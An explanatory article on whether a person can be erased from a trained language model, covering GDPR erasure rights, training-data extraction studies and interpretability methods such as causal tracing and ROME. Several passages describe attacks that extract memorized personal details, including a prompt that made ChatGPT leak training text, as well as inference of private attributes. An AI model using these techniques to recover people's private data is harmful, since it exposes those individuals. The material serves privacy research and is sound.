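# Erasing a person from a trained AI model: where the knowledge sits and whether it can be removed

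## What erasing a person from a model would mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies train these models on enormous collections of documents, mostly from the public web, and the models can then answer questions about many of the people named in those documents. Few of those people agreed to this. European law gives individuals a right to have organizations erase their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that engineers and policymakers have hoped since about 2016 to honor that right through machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

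Suppose twelve documents on the web name Anna Brandt, a physiotherapist in a mid-sized German town. Most are routine, such as her practice's own page, directory entries and the results of a charity run. One is a local newspaper report that prosecutors had charged her with fraud. They dropped the charge some months later, but the article was never updated. An AI company collected all twelve documents as training text. Anna writes to the company and asks it to erase her.

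### The parts of a language model

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers. The open models used in most unlearning experiments have 7 or 8 billion of them. During training, software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this across the whole collection of texts. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and companies use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and Anna's twelve documents are not stored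 with them as files.

A model has a stack of layers between its input and output (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how information moves between layers, and researchers still use their description. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After any layer, the vector therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final sum into probabilities for the next token.

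Inside a layer, attention first moves information between tokens. At the position of "Brandt", for example, it can add the information that the previous word was "Anna". Then a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. If the stream enters the layer as *h*, attention adds *a*, and the MLP computes *m* from *h + a*, then the stream leaves as *h + a + m*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which attention moves "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and an MLP combines the pieces into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. "Anna" and "Brandt" could be combined in the same way if the pair appeared often enough in the training data.

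An MLP consists of neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a pair of vectors. The first detects a pattern in the residual stream, and the stronger the match, the more of the second vector the neuron adds back to the stream. MLPs often retrieve facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey of research on the insides of models.

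If Anna were a customer of the company, its customer database would have a row for her, and the company could use a key to find that row and delete it without changing the others. A network has no such key, because training does not organize weights by source. Each training step can shift any of the weights, so one weight carries small effects of many documents, including Anna's. The company also can't count on finding a neuron that responds only to her. Barez and colleagues explain that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to humans. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts end up "smeared" across the network, in the words of *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). Switching off a neuron that helps to produce Anna's profession might also damage the model's knowledge of something unrelated to her.

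Bogen and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot neatly locate one training document inside a model's weights and cut it out. They may be slightly too pessimistic about locating knowledge of famous names. Yona and colleagues found single neurons in an open model of 7 billion weights that each affected recall of one well-known entity. Suppressing such a neuron removed most of the model's recall of that entity and left its recall of others nearly intact. But their clearest results concern popular entities, and Anna, with only twelve documents, is not one.

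### Where a statement about her can come from

Suppose someone asks the model whether Anna Brandt has ever been in trouble with the law, and its answer is yes. The model may have produced that answer in any of four ways.

The model may have memorized the newspaper's sentence word for word, or nearly so. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) cites estimates that models can memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training data verbatim. Models are more likely to memorize text that recurs often in the training data, so the model probably hasn't memorized a local report that appeared once, but is more likely to have done so if twenty sites copied it.

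More often the model outputs a learned fact, linking the name to the fraud charge in words that no document contains. Several documents with different wording can contribute to one such link, and then none of them is the source in any useful sense. Learned facts and verbatim recall both count as memorization, meaning that the model has retained information from particular training documents.

The answer may also be an inference from context. Bogen and colleagues imagine a company that retrains its model without one person's records. A user then types in that person's address and demographic details, and the model combines them with patterns from similar people to produce a statement about the person's health. In Anna's case, the inference might start from a user mentioning that her practice closed abruptly for three months. The assistant might also find the old article through a web search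 and add it to the model's input, in which case the weights would not need to contain anything about her. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) warns that search indexes, caches and an assistant's stored memories can all bring information back after a company has removed it from the model.

The model may also have made the statement up. A model that holds no information about Anna can still generate a fluent sentence saying that a court convicted her. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without any of the documents containing a particular phone number may still generate that number from what it has learned about numbers in general. The law may still cover invented statements. EU law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and it grants a right to correct *inaccurate* personal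 data, which would make no sense if only true statements qualified.

A reader usually cannot tell from the answer which of these happened. The difference is important for erasure because only recall and learned facts depend on the twelve documents. A model that never saw those documents can still infer or invent details about her, and it may invent more because it lacks the facts they contain.

### Three things the company could do

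The most thorough way to meet Anna's request would be to delete the twelve documents from the training collection and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the "gold standard", and they judge cheaper methods against such a model, which they call the retrained reference model. Retraining guarantees only that the deleted documents have had no effect on the new weights. It is usually too expensive, and thousands of other people may send the same request. A company could collect requests and retrain once for each batch, but it would still have to retrain repeatedly as new requests arrived.

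Finding the documents is also hard, because nobody sorts training collections by person. A search for "Anna Brandt" also returns other women of that name, and it misses the page that mentions only "the physiotherapist on Market Street". Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures with the person in the background. The same question applies to text such as the list of runners from the charity race.

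Alternatively, the company can keep its model and alter the weights. Most methods fine-tune the model to make it worse at predicting a forget set, the texts whose influence should go, while trying to preserve its performance on a retain set, the texts whose influence should stay. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, gradient ascent, which runs the training step in reverse on the forget set. This often harms the model's general ability, since most of the words in a passage about Anna are ordinary words that the model needs elsewhere. A related technique, knowledge editing, replaces one association with another. Formal definitions differ on how closely the result must match the retrained reference model. Xu and colleagues caution that a change in the weights does not by itself show that the information has gone.

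The easiest option is output blocking, where the company leaves the weights unchanged and adds a filter that stops answers about Anna. The filter has to recognize her, so the company must keep her name on file. It also protects her only within the company's own product, because anyone who obtained the weights could run them without the filter. Training the model to decline such questions does change the weights, but Xu and colleagues point out that a refusal does not show that the information has been removed.

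These remedies address different complaints, and calling all of them "unlearning" causes a lot of confusion. Only blocking can catch statements the model infers or invents, and it leaves everything the model memorized in place. Retraining removes the influence of the documents but guarantees nothing about what the new model will say. It resolves Anna's complaint if she objects to the company's use of her data, but a good filter might serve her better if she is worried about a patient asking a chatbot about her past.

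### One sentence or the whole person

Anna's request is also ambiguous because she may want to remove only the fraud charge from the model, or everything about her. Qiu and colleagues distinguish sample-level unlearning, which targets particular texts, from entity-level unlearning, which targets all knowledge associated with a person or thing. Entity-level unlearning is much harder because facts about Anna overlap with facts about her business partner, her street and her profession, which the model should keep. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the same distinction between the Harry Potter books, which are a definite set of texts, and the concept of Harry Potter, which has spread through the model and has no list of sources.

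In practice, researchers usually approximate erasing a person by writing or generating a set of sentences about them, called a forget set, and making the model unlearn those sentences. Xu and colleagues note that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed to what the model holds, and a fact nobody listed may survive. Testing the model only on the listed sentences would not reveal that fact.

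### The right to erasure

Anna's legal claim rests on Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The regulation places its duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Under Article 17 a controller must erase a person's data without undue delay if any one of six grounds applies:

- the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
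- the person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis exists;
- the person objects, and no legitimate grounds override the objection;
- the processing was unlawful;
- EU or national law requires erasure;
- the controller collected the data when offering online services to a child.

Anna never gave consent, so she has none to withdraw. She could argue that the company processed her data unlawfully, but her most natural route is to object. Article 21 lets a person object, on grounds relating to their particular situation, to processing that the controller justifies by a public task or by legitimate interests. The controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, the objector needed compelling grounds. The company has one month to tell Anna what it has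 done, or up to three if the request is complex.

Article 15 also gives Anna the right to know whether the company processes data about her and to get a copy of it. Article 16 gives her the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. For the fraud charge, that might suit her better than erasure, since an accurate record would show that prosecutors dropped it. The company can easily honor both rights when the data is in a database row. This is harder with a network, because the company can't print out what the weights hold about her or overwrite it in one place.

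The right to erasure in Article 17 does not apply where processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for legal claims, or for archiving, research and statistics that erasure would seriously impair. National law can add exceptions, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, points to further restrictions in the Irish statute. The newspaper that reported Anna's charge has an obvious defense in freedom of expression. An AI company's claim to the same defense is weaker and largely untested, though a case about search engines came close to testing it.

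That case is *Google Spain SL v AEPD*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union on 13 May 2014 under the older directive. In 2010, a Mr. González complained to the Spanish data protection authority that Google's results for his name led to old announcements in the newspaper La Vanguardia of a property auction to recover social security debts (Margoni, 2014, *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*). The authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper and upheld the one against Google (The Conversation, *Google court ruling creates a more forgetful internet*), and Google went to court.

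The court rejected Google's argument that he should take the matter up with the publisher. It reasoned that searching for a name gives any internet user a structured overview of a person's life that would otherwise be very hard to assemble, and that this can intrude on privacy more than the original page does. Google therefore had to remove the links from results for his name, even if the newspaper's page was lawful, accurate and still online. The court held that lawful processing of accurate data can become unlawful over time, and that the person need not show any harm. It also observed that a publisher may be able to invoke an exemption for journalism, which did not appear to cover a search engine.

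A chatbot that answers "Who is Anna Brandt?" also assembles a profile from scattered pages, so the court's reasoning applies to it fairly well. The remedy applies less neatly, because the court ordered Google to stop showing links for a name while the announcements themselves stayed online. That resembles output blocking far more than retraining. Article 17 provides a right to erasure, but whether that right covers a model depends partly on whether the weights themselves are personal data, and regulators disagree about that.

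*Google Spain* also explains why a politician would have a weaker claim than Anna. The court said that an individual's rights generally outweigh both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information, but that a role in public life can reverse that result. Voters have a strong interest in knowing about a fraud charge against a finance minister, even if prosecutors later dropped it, while hardly anyone has a comparable interest in the charge against Anna.

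Public figures also differ technically, since what a model holds about someone depends on that person's public recognition, as Nolte and colleagues observe. A minister appears in many thousands of documents. Ministers, actors and athletes are therefore convenient subjects for experiments, because researchers can check what the model held about them before and after attempting removal. Anna has the stronger legal claim, but she appears in only twelve documents, so it is much harder to establish what there is to remove.

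## What models reveal about named people when questioned

The obvious way to find out what a model holds about Anna Brandt is to ask it. Security researchers have done this on a large scale. They feed the model text without examining its internals, then compare its output with the training documents to tell what it memorized from what it invented. Most of these experiments use fairly small open models because anyone can search their training data.

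### Personal details in GPT-2

Researchers used to expect large language models to memorize very little. They linked memorization to overfitting, in which a model predicts its training text much better than new text, and large language models showed almost no such gap. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested this expectation in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, using GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2 and looked for ones it predicted unusually well compared with a baseline, such as a smaller model or a file-compression program. They inspected 1,800 candidates, using web searches and OpenAI's checks against the training data, and found that 604 were memorized text.

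Forty-six of the 604 contained names of individuals outside the news, and 16 contained contact details of private people. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. GPT-2 also reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in exactly one training document.

That last result may overstate the risk to Anna, because a single document can repeat a name many times. When the researchers tried to recover web links that all came from one document, GPT-2 produced every link that occurred there at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. OpenAI had also trained GPT-2 on the whole collection about twelve times. A newspaper report that names Anna once or twice is probably much harder to extract than the chat log.

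Some of the memorized text had since disappeared from its original web pages. If the newspaper deleted its report about Anna tomorrow, a model trained last year would not change. GPT-2 also combined memorized details from separate events. One output described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named as the murderer a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting.

The 604 passages amount to about 0.1 percent of the 600,000, but this is a very loose minimum, because the team inspected only 1,800.

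### Size, repetition and prompt length

Several of the same researchers then measured what makes memorization more likely in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). They used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, trained on a public 825-gigabyte dataset called the Pile. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and had it continue by always choosing the most probable next token. A passage counted as memorized only if the model exactly reproduced the next 50 tokens, about 25 words.

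Each tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share of passages recovered. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the Pile, but reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times far more often. The largest model completed 33 percent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 percent after 450. The researchers had deliberately filled this sample with repeated passages, so these percentages are useful for comparison but are a poor guide to how much the models memorized overall. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile.

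To test whether larger models are simply better at predicting text they have never seen, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. Most of the difference must come from GPT-Neo's training on the text.

Given these results, the model is more likely to reproduce the address of Anna's practice than the one newspaper report she wants gone. Business directories copy from one another, so the address may appear in nearly the same words on several sites.

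### A commercial chatbot

Companies train chatbots to hold conversations and to decline some requests, and for a while this training seemed to stop them from reproducing memorized training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first tried the older extraction methods on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Only 0.02 percent of the tokens it generated belonged to memorized passages, compared with about 0.85 percent for a sister model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation.

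The team then found a kind of prompt that made the chatbot drop its conversational style and produce ordinary web text, and memorized text came out about 150 times as often. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team compared the output with nine terabytes of web text from public collections. This comparison missed many matches. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 online, but only 70 were in their collection.

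The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays. They found that 16.9 percent contained details that also occurred in the nine terabytes of text. Among outputs that appeared to contain personal details, 85.8 percent contained real ones. These rates are for the chatbot under attack, and an ordinary user would have seen such details much less often. The attack did not work on any other commercial model the team tested, but it showed that this chatbot's chat training had left the memorized text in place.

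How far this applies to today's largest commercial models is uncertain. They are bigger, so they should memorize more, but outsiders still can't check their output against the actual training data.

### From passages to people

Anna's main concern is whether a model connects her name with a fraud charge, not whether it can recite 25 words of a newspaper report exactly. Some studies come closer to measuring such connections.

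Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on three collections: cases from the European Court of Human Rights, reviews of healthcare providers, and emails made public after the collapse of the American company Enron. They then simulated three kinds of attacker. The first knows nothing about the data and collects the names that the model generates. The second has a sentence with the name blacked out and tries to recover it. The third also has a list of candidate names.

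From a version with 774 million weights, the attacker who knew nothing extracted 23 percent of the names in the court cases but only 7 percent of those in the emails. About 30 percent of the names the court-case model generated were real ones from those cases. Given a sentence from a court case with the name blacked out, an attacker recovered the right name 18 percent of the time, or 70 percent of the time when choosing from 100 candidates. The team excluded names that GPT-2 could already produce before fine-tuning, so famous people do not inflate the results. Names that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often, and some leaked after occurring only once. Still, these were small models fine-tuned on narrow collections full of names, and a general web collection contains far more names that a model could produce instead of the right one.

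Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Analyzing Entity-level Memorization in Large Language Models*, defined memorization at the level of entities, such as names, dates and places. The tester prompts the model with some of the entities in a training document, enough to identify that document. If the output contains another entity from the document that was not in the prompt, that entity counts as memorized. In Anna's case, the tester might supply the newspaper, the date and the charge, and see whether the model produces her name.

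Researchers tested GPT-Neo models on the Enron emails by supplying some of the sender, recipient, date and content and asking for what was missing. They used training to find prompts, made of strings of numbers instead of words, that best drew out the answer. On the model with 6 billion weights, these prompts recovered about three times as much as handwritten ones. Accuracy averaged more than 10 percent for combinations of details that occurred more than 50 times, and reached 61.2 percent for some that occurred more than 200 times.

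Training a prompt could teach the model the answers, so Zhou and colleagues ran the same procedure on two models of similar size that were not known to have trained on these emails. Those models got at most 0.4 percent right. The name "entity-level" can mislead, because this test shows whether a model can supply one missing detail from one document, while entity-level unlearning has to deal with everything the model holds about a person.

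### Asking more than once

Most of these studies let the model answer once and record a success or a failure. But chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues therefore asked how many attempts a user would need to extract memorized text (*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, 2024).

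Let *p* be the probability that one attempt produces the target text. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In one example, Pythia, an open model with 12 billion weights, had to complete a 50-token passage. When it generated the most probable token at each step, it got the first 36 right but missed the 37th, because the correct token was only the second most probable. When it sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, it produced the whole passage 16.2 percent of the time. At that rate, six attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.838⁶), and about 13 attempts give 90 percent.

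Much smaller probabilities matter as well. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the sentence about Anna's charge, one test would almost certainly miss it, but a thousand attempts would have a 63 percent chance of producing it at least once. Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can instead get *p* from a single query by multiplying them along the sentence.

Hayes and colleagues applied this to 10,000 Enron emails. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 1.3 percent of them when it always chose the most probable token, and 9.04 percent when allowed enough random attempts. For the model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 percent. The usual test can also exaggerate the risk. With the smaller model, a user needed more than 17 attempts per email to have even odds of recovering as many emails as that test had counted. Hayes and colleagues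 decline to say how many attempts should count as a leak, but suggest tolerating less risk for personal details than for generic phrases. A similar question arises in law, where the test includes the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

The same technique works on longer texts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from open models.

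### How much fits, and about whom

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, based on hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. As the training data grew, the models memorized until they reached this capacity, and then relied increasingly on general patterns. If the estimate holds for a model with 8 billion weights, that model could store about 3.6 gigabytes. The figure depends on the set-up, though. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per weight for small models that had to memorize random labels. At that rate, the model with 8 billion weights would store less than 0.8 gigabytes.

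By either figure, the model is too small to hold a complete copy of the web, but it could still hold the facts about Anna. Her name, profession and fraud charge would take up perhaps a hundred bytes. Whether the model stored them depends on how training on those twelve documents changed its weights, which can't be determined from an average capacity.

Size still seems to matter among more recent open models. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 to 12 billion weights revealed more personal details than smaller ones even before fine-tuning, which did not consistently increase the number. In a separate test on a model with 1 billion weights, extraction rates differed markedly across seven languages, so a test in English may be a poor guide to what a model would reveal about Anna in German.

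The people in these experiments are not very typical of those who ask for erasure. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) reports that private individuals make 84 percent of the requests to Google to remove links from its results. Extraction studies do include private people, such as the 16 whose contact details researchers extracted from GPT-2. But many rely on the Enron emails, which were written by private people whose inboxes are far more public than most. The studies also generally start from a collection of text and count what leaks, rather than starting from someone like Anna and trying to list everything the model holds about her. Such a list would be hard to make from outside, because few people besides Anna could check the answers.

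Nolte and colleagues write that if someone's information was on a website, GPT probably has information about them. That claim seems too strong for someone who appears in twelve documents. The extraction results show that a model can retain rare details, but that extraction doesn't recover most of them.

### Lucky guesses

A model may give correct personal details by guessing. If a prompt mentions Jane Smith, a model that has never seen her email address might well produce jane.smith@gmail.com. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that much of the reported leakage is guessing of this kind. They tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion weights, on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, and checked the results against the models' public training data.

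The largest model correctly completed about 1.1 percent of the email addresses and 0.2 percent of the phone numbers when prompted with the text that preceded each one in training. Luo and colleagues then measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt. They divided the length of the longest string of characters shared by the prompt and the answer by the length of the answer. The average was 0.90 for the email addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When they counted only cases below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a nearly identical number in the prompt, such as the fax number of the same office.

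Given only a name, the largest model correctly produced 0.06 percent of the email addresses. About 80 percent of the addresses the three models got right this way were Gmail addresses, and most of them closely followed the person's name. The models could also produce addresses that were not in their training data if the prompt contained enough clues.

This is a serious problem for studies that count every correct email address as a leak, but it doesn't account for the other results. GPT-2 reproduced a random 36-character identifier that occurred in a single training document, which it could not plausibly have guessed. Hayes and colleagues checked for guessing directly by measuring how often their model would produce emails it had never seen. Even when they counted any email with a 10 percent chance of appearing, the rate stayed at practically zero up to 50,000 attempts.

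The test by Luo and colleagues can also miss real memories, because it excludes every address that resembles its owner's name, including any the model memorized. It covers contact details, which follow patterns, whereas a fraud charge against Anna Brandt can't be guessed from her name.

### Inference from the prompt

Models can also reach correct answers by inference. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models text from real Reddit profiles and asked for attributes such as the writer's location, income and sex. The models were correct up to 85 percent of the time on the first guess and up to 95 percent within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of using human readers. Neither removing identifying details from the text beforehand nor the models' safety training reliably prevented this.

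This may be as bad as a leak for the people concerned, but the clues were in the prompt. The weights supplied general knowledge, such as which expressions people use in which city.

Testing what a model remembers about Anna is also difficult because it may infer the right answer from clues in the question, without any memory of her. The cleanest check is to put the same question to a model that never trained on the twelve documents and compare the answers. Carlini and colleagues did something similar when they used GPT-2 as a baseline for GPT-Neo. For a commercial model, this check would require the costly retrained reference model.

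### When the model says nothing

If Anna asks the chatbot about herself and it replies that it has no information about her, she might conclude that there is nothing to erase.

Nasr and colleagues tested how reliable such a reply is. They took the 1,000 longest passages their attack had extracted from ChatGPT, so they knew the model had memorized them. Then they gave the chatbot the beginning of each passage in the normal way and asked for the rest. It completed the last 50 tokens in 3.5 percent of cases, so an auditor who tested only the chatbot this way would have missed nearly all of these passages. The sister model without conversational training completed 75 percent of them.

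A model may not reveal something it has memorized because of its chat training, or because the prompt is wrong. In the GPT-2 study, the team found 273 memorized passages by prompting with short snippets of web text, but could not reliably reproduce any of them by using the same snippet again. The model reproduced nearly all of them when the prompt contained all the text that preceded the passage in the original document. A third possible reason is that the answer is improbable enough for a few attempts to miss it.

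The company is in a much better position than Anna because it has the training documents, the weights and probably a copy of the model from before the chat training. It can give that copy the opening of the newspaper report and calculate the probability of the next sentence, without waiting for the model to write it. A high probability would be strong evidence that the model had memorized the report. A low probability would show only that the model was unlikely to produce that wording after that prompt, and it might still connect Anna with the charge when someone phrases the question differently.

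## Where knowledge about a person sits inside a language model

The company that trained the model can record every vector the model computes while answering a question about Anna Brandt, change some of those vectors and see whether the answer changes. If these experiments showed that a small set of weights held the facts about her, the company could try to delete only those weights. Researchers have run many such experiments, almost all on well-known subjects and on open models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

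### From a name to an answer

Given the prompt "Barack Obama's spouse is named", a model has to produce "Michelle" at the last position, but Obama's name is several tokens earlier. Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking attention at different layers shows where in the model this happens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion weights, 28 layers). They gave each model about 1,200 short factual prompts that it completed correctly, and measured how much blocking particular connections lowered the probability of the right answer. Their results suggest that recall has three steps.

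The model first builds a representation of the person at the last token of the name. In the example, attention brings "Barack" to the position of "Obama", and the MLPs in the early layers then add attributes there. By the middle layers, the vector at that position contains many facts about Obama, whether or not the prompt asks for them. Geva and colleagues checked this by converting such vectors into words, as the model does after its last layer. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top words in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. Cancelling the output of the early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

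Next, the relation ("spouse") moves to the last position. Blocking this transfer lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent.

In the upper layers, attention then reads from the position of the name and carries the answer to the last position. Blocking this step lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Attention also selects the answer from the vector at the name, where the right answer ranked about 1,000th among the roughly 50,000 tokens the model can produce. In attention's output, it ranked first. Attention delivered the final answer this way for 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 prompts.

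Attention itself seems to store some of the knowledge. Attention in each layer consists of parallel units called heads. In 30 percent of the cases where attention delivered the answer in GPT-2 (39 percent in GPT-J), a head's weights linked the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads. A company that erased knowledge about a person only from the MLPs could therefore leave some of it in the model.

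In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that two newer models, the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2, also assemble the name early and transfer the answer late.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had earlier looked for the vectors that matter most to a single fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model answers "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for the name, so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one vector to its value from the first run. The effect of that vector is:

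P(right answer, noise with one vector restored) − P(right answer, noise only)

A large effect means that the restored vector carried information the answer depended on.

Across 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP output at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention output.

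Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, while Geva and colleagues gave early-layer MLPs a larger role. Both groups agree that the model looks up the person at the last token of the name, and this finding has held up well.

### Rewriting a fact

If an MLP stores a fact, changing the MLP's weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues based an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on this idea. ROME treats one weight matrix in an MLP, *W*, as a lookup table. When the model reaches the end of a name, the MLP's neurons produce a pattern of activity, the key *k*. Multiplying *W* by *k* gives the value *Wk*, which the MLP adds to the residual stream.

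To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first averages the key over several short texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value *v* that would make the model answer "Paris" while barely changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces the matrix with:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

*C* summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, which the team estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*, so the table now returns the new value for this name. For any other key *q*, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, a number that is small when *q* has little in common with *k*, so most other entries barely change.

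The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning that it is the product of one column and one row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this regularity to identify the edited layer.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J with 2,000 false statements. After an edit, the model preferred the new answer to the old one 99.9 percent of the time, or 99.1 percent when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the correct answer 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.0 percent before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement changed the target just as reliably, but the model then preferred the correct answer for similar subjects only 10.3 percent of the time.

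ROME replaces a stored fact with a new one, so it could suit Anna if she wanted a correction, such as that prosecutors dropped the charge, but it is less suited to erasure. The edited model also tends to add details that were not part of the edit. After Meng and colleagues changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 produced text saying that he invented the first vaccine. They warn that an edited model will produce plausible new claims with no basis in evidence.

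### Tracing doesn't show where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits to a fact work better at layers where its trace is stronger. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J had completed correctly, then edited each one with ROME at several layers.

Tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict whether editing that layer would succeed. At layer 6, where the editing method ROME normally edits the model GPT-J, the correlation between tracing strength and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. ROME succeeded more than 96 percent of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, even though many facts appeared to be stored in other layers.

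The team also tried several other kinds of edit, including erasing facts by lowering the probability of the true answer. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same running sum. If so, an edit can change the answer while the original fact remains in the weights of other layers, and researchers have recovered original facts from the vectors between layers after an edit. A company could trace the fraud charge to a layer, edit that layer and get an answer that omits the charge, yet still not have removed it from the model. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a fact was stored, although many earlier studies had used it as such. The experiment doesn't invalidate causal tracing as a way to follow information through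 a model.

### Entity cells

Tracing and ROME deal with one fact at a time, but Anna wants the company to remove a person. Earlier researchers had looked for neurons tied to single facts, but edits to those neurons hardly worked in tests by Meng and colleagues. Yona and colleagues searched for neurons tied to a whole entity (a person, place or thing) and called them entity cells.

The search starts with prompts about different aspects of the same entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each neuron, the researchers record its activation *a* at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they subtract the neuron's average activation μ on 399 unrelated prompts and divide by its standard deviation σ on those prompts:

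z = (a − μ) / σ

Each neuron then gets a stability score across the prompts about the entity:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Both formulas also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The score is high for neurons that respond strongly and consistently. Suppose one neuron has *z* values of 10 and 12 on two prompts, and another has 2 and 20. Both average 11, but the first scores 121 and the second about 13. The neuron with the highest score in the whole network becomes the candidate cell for that entity.

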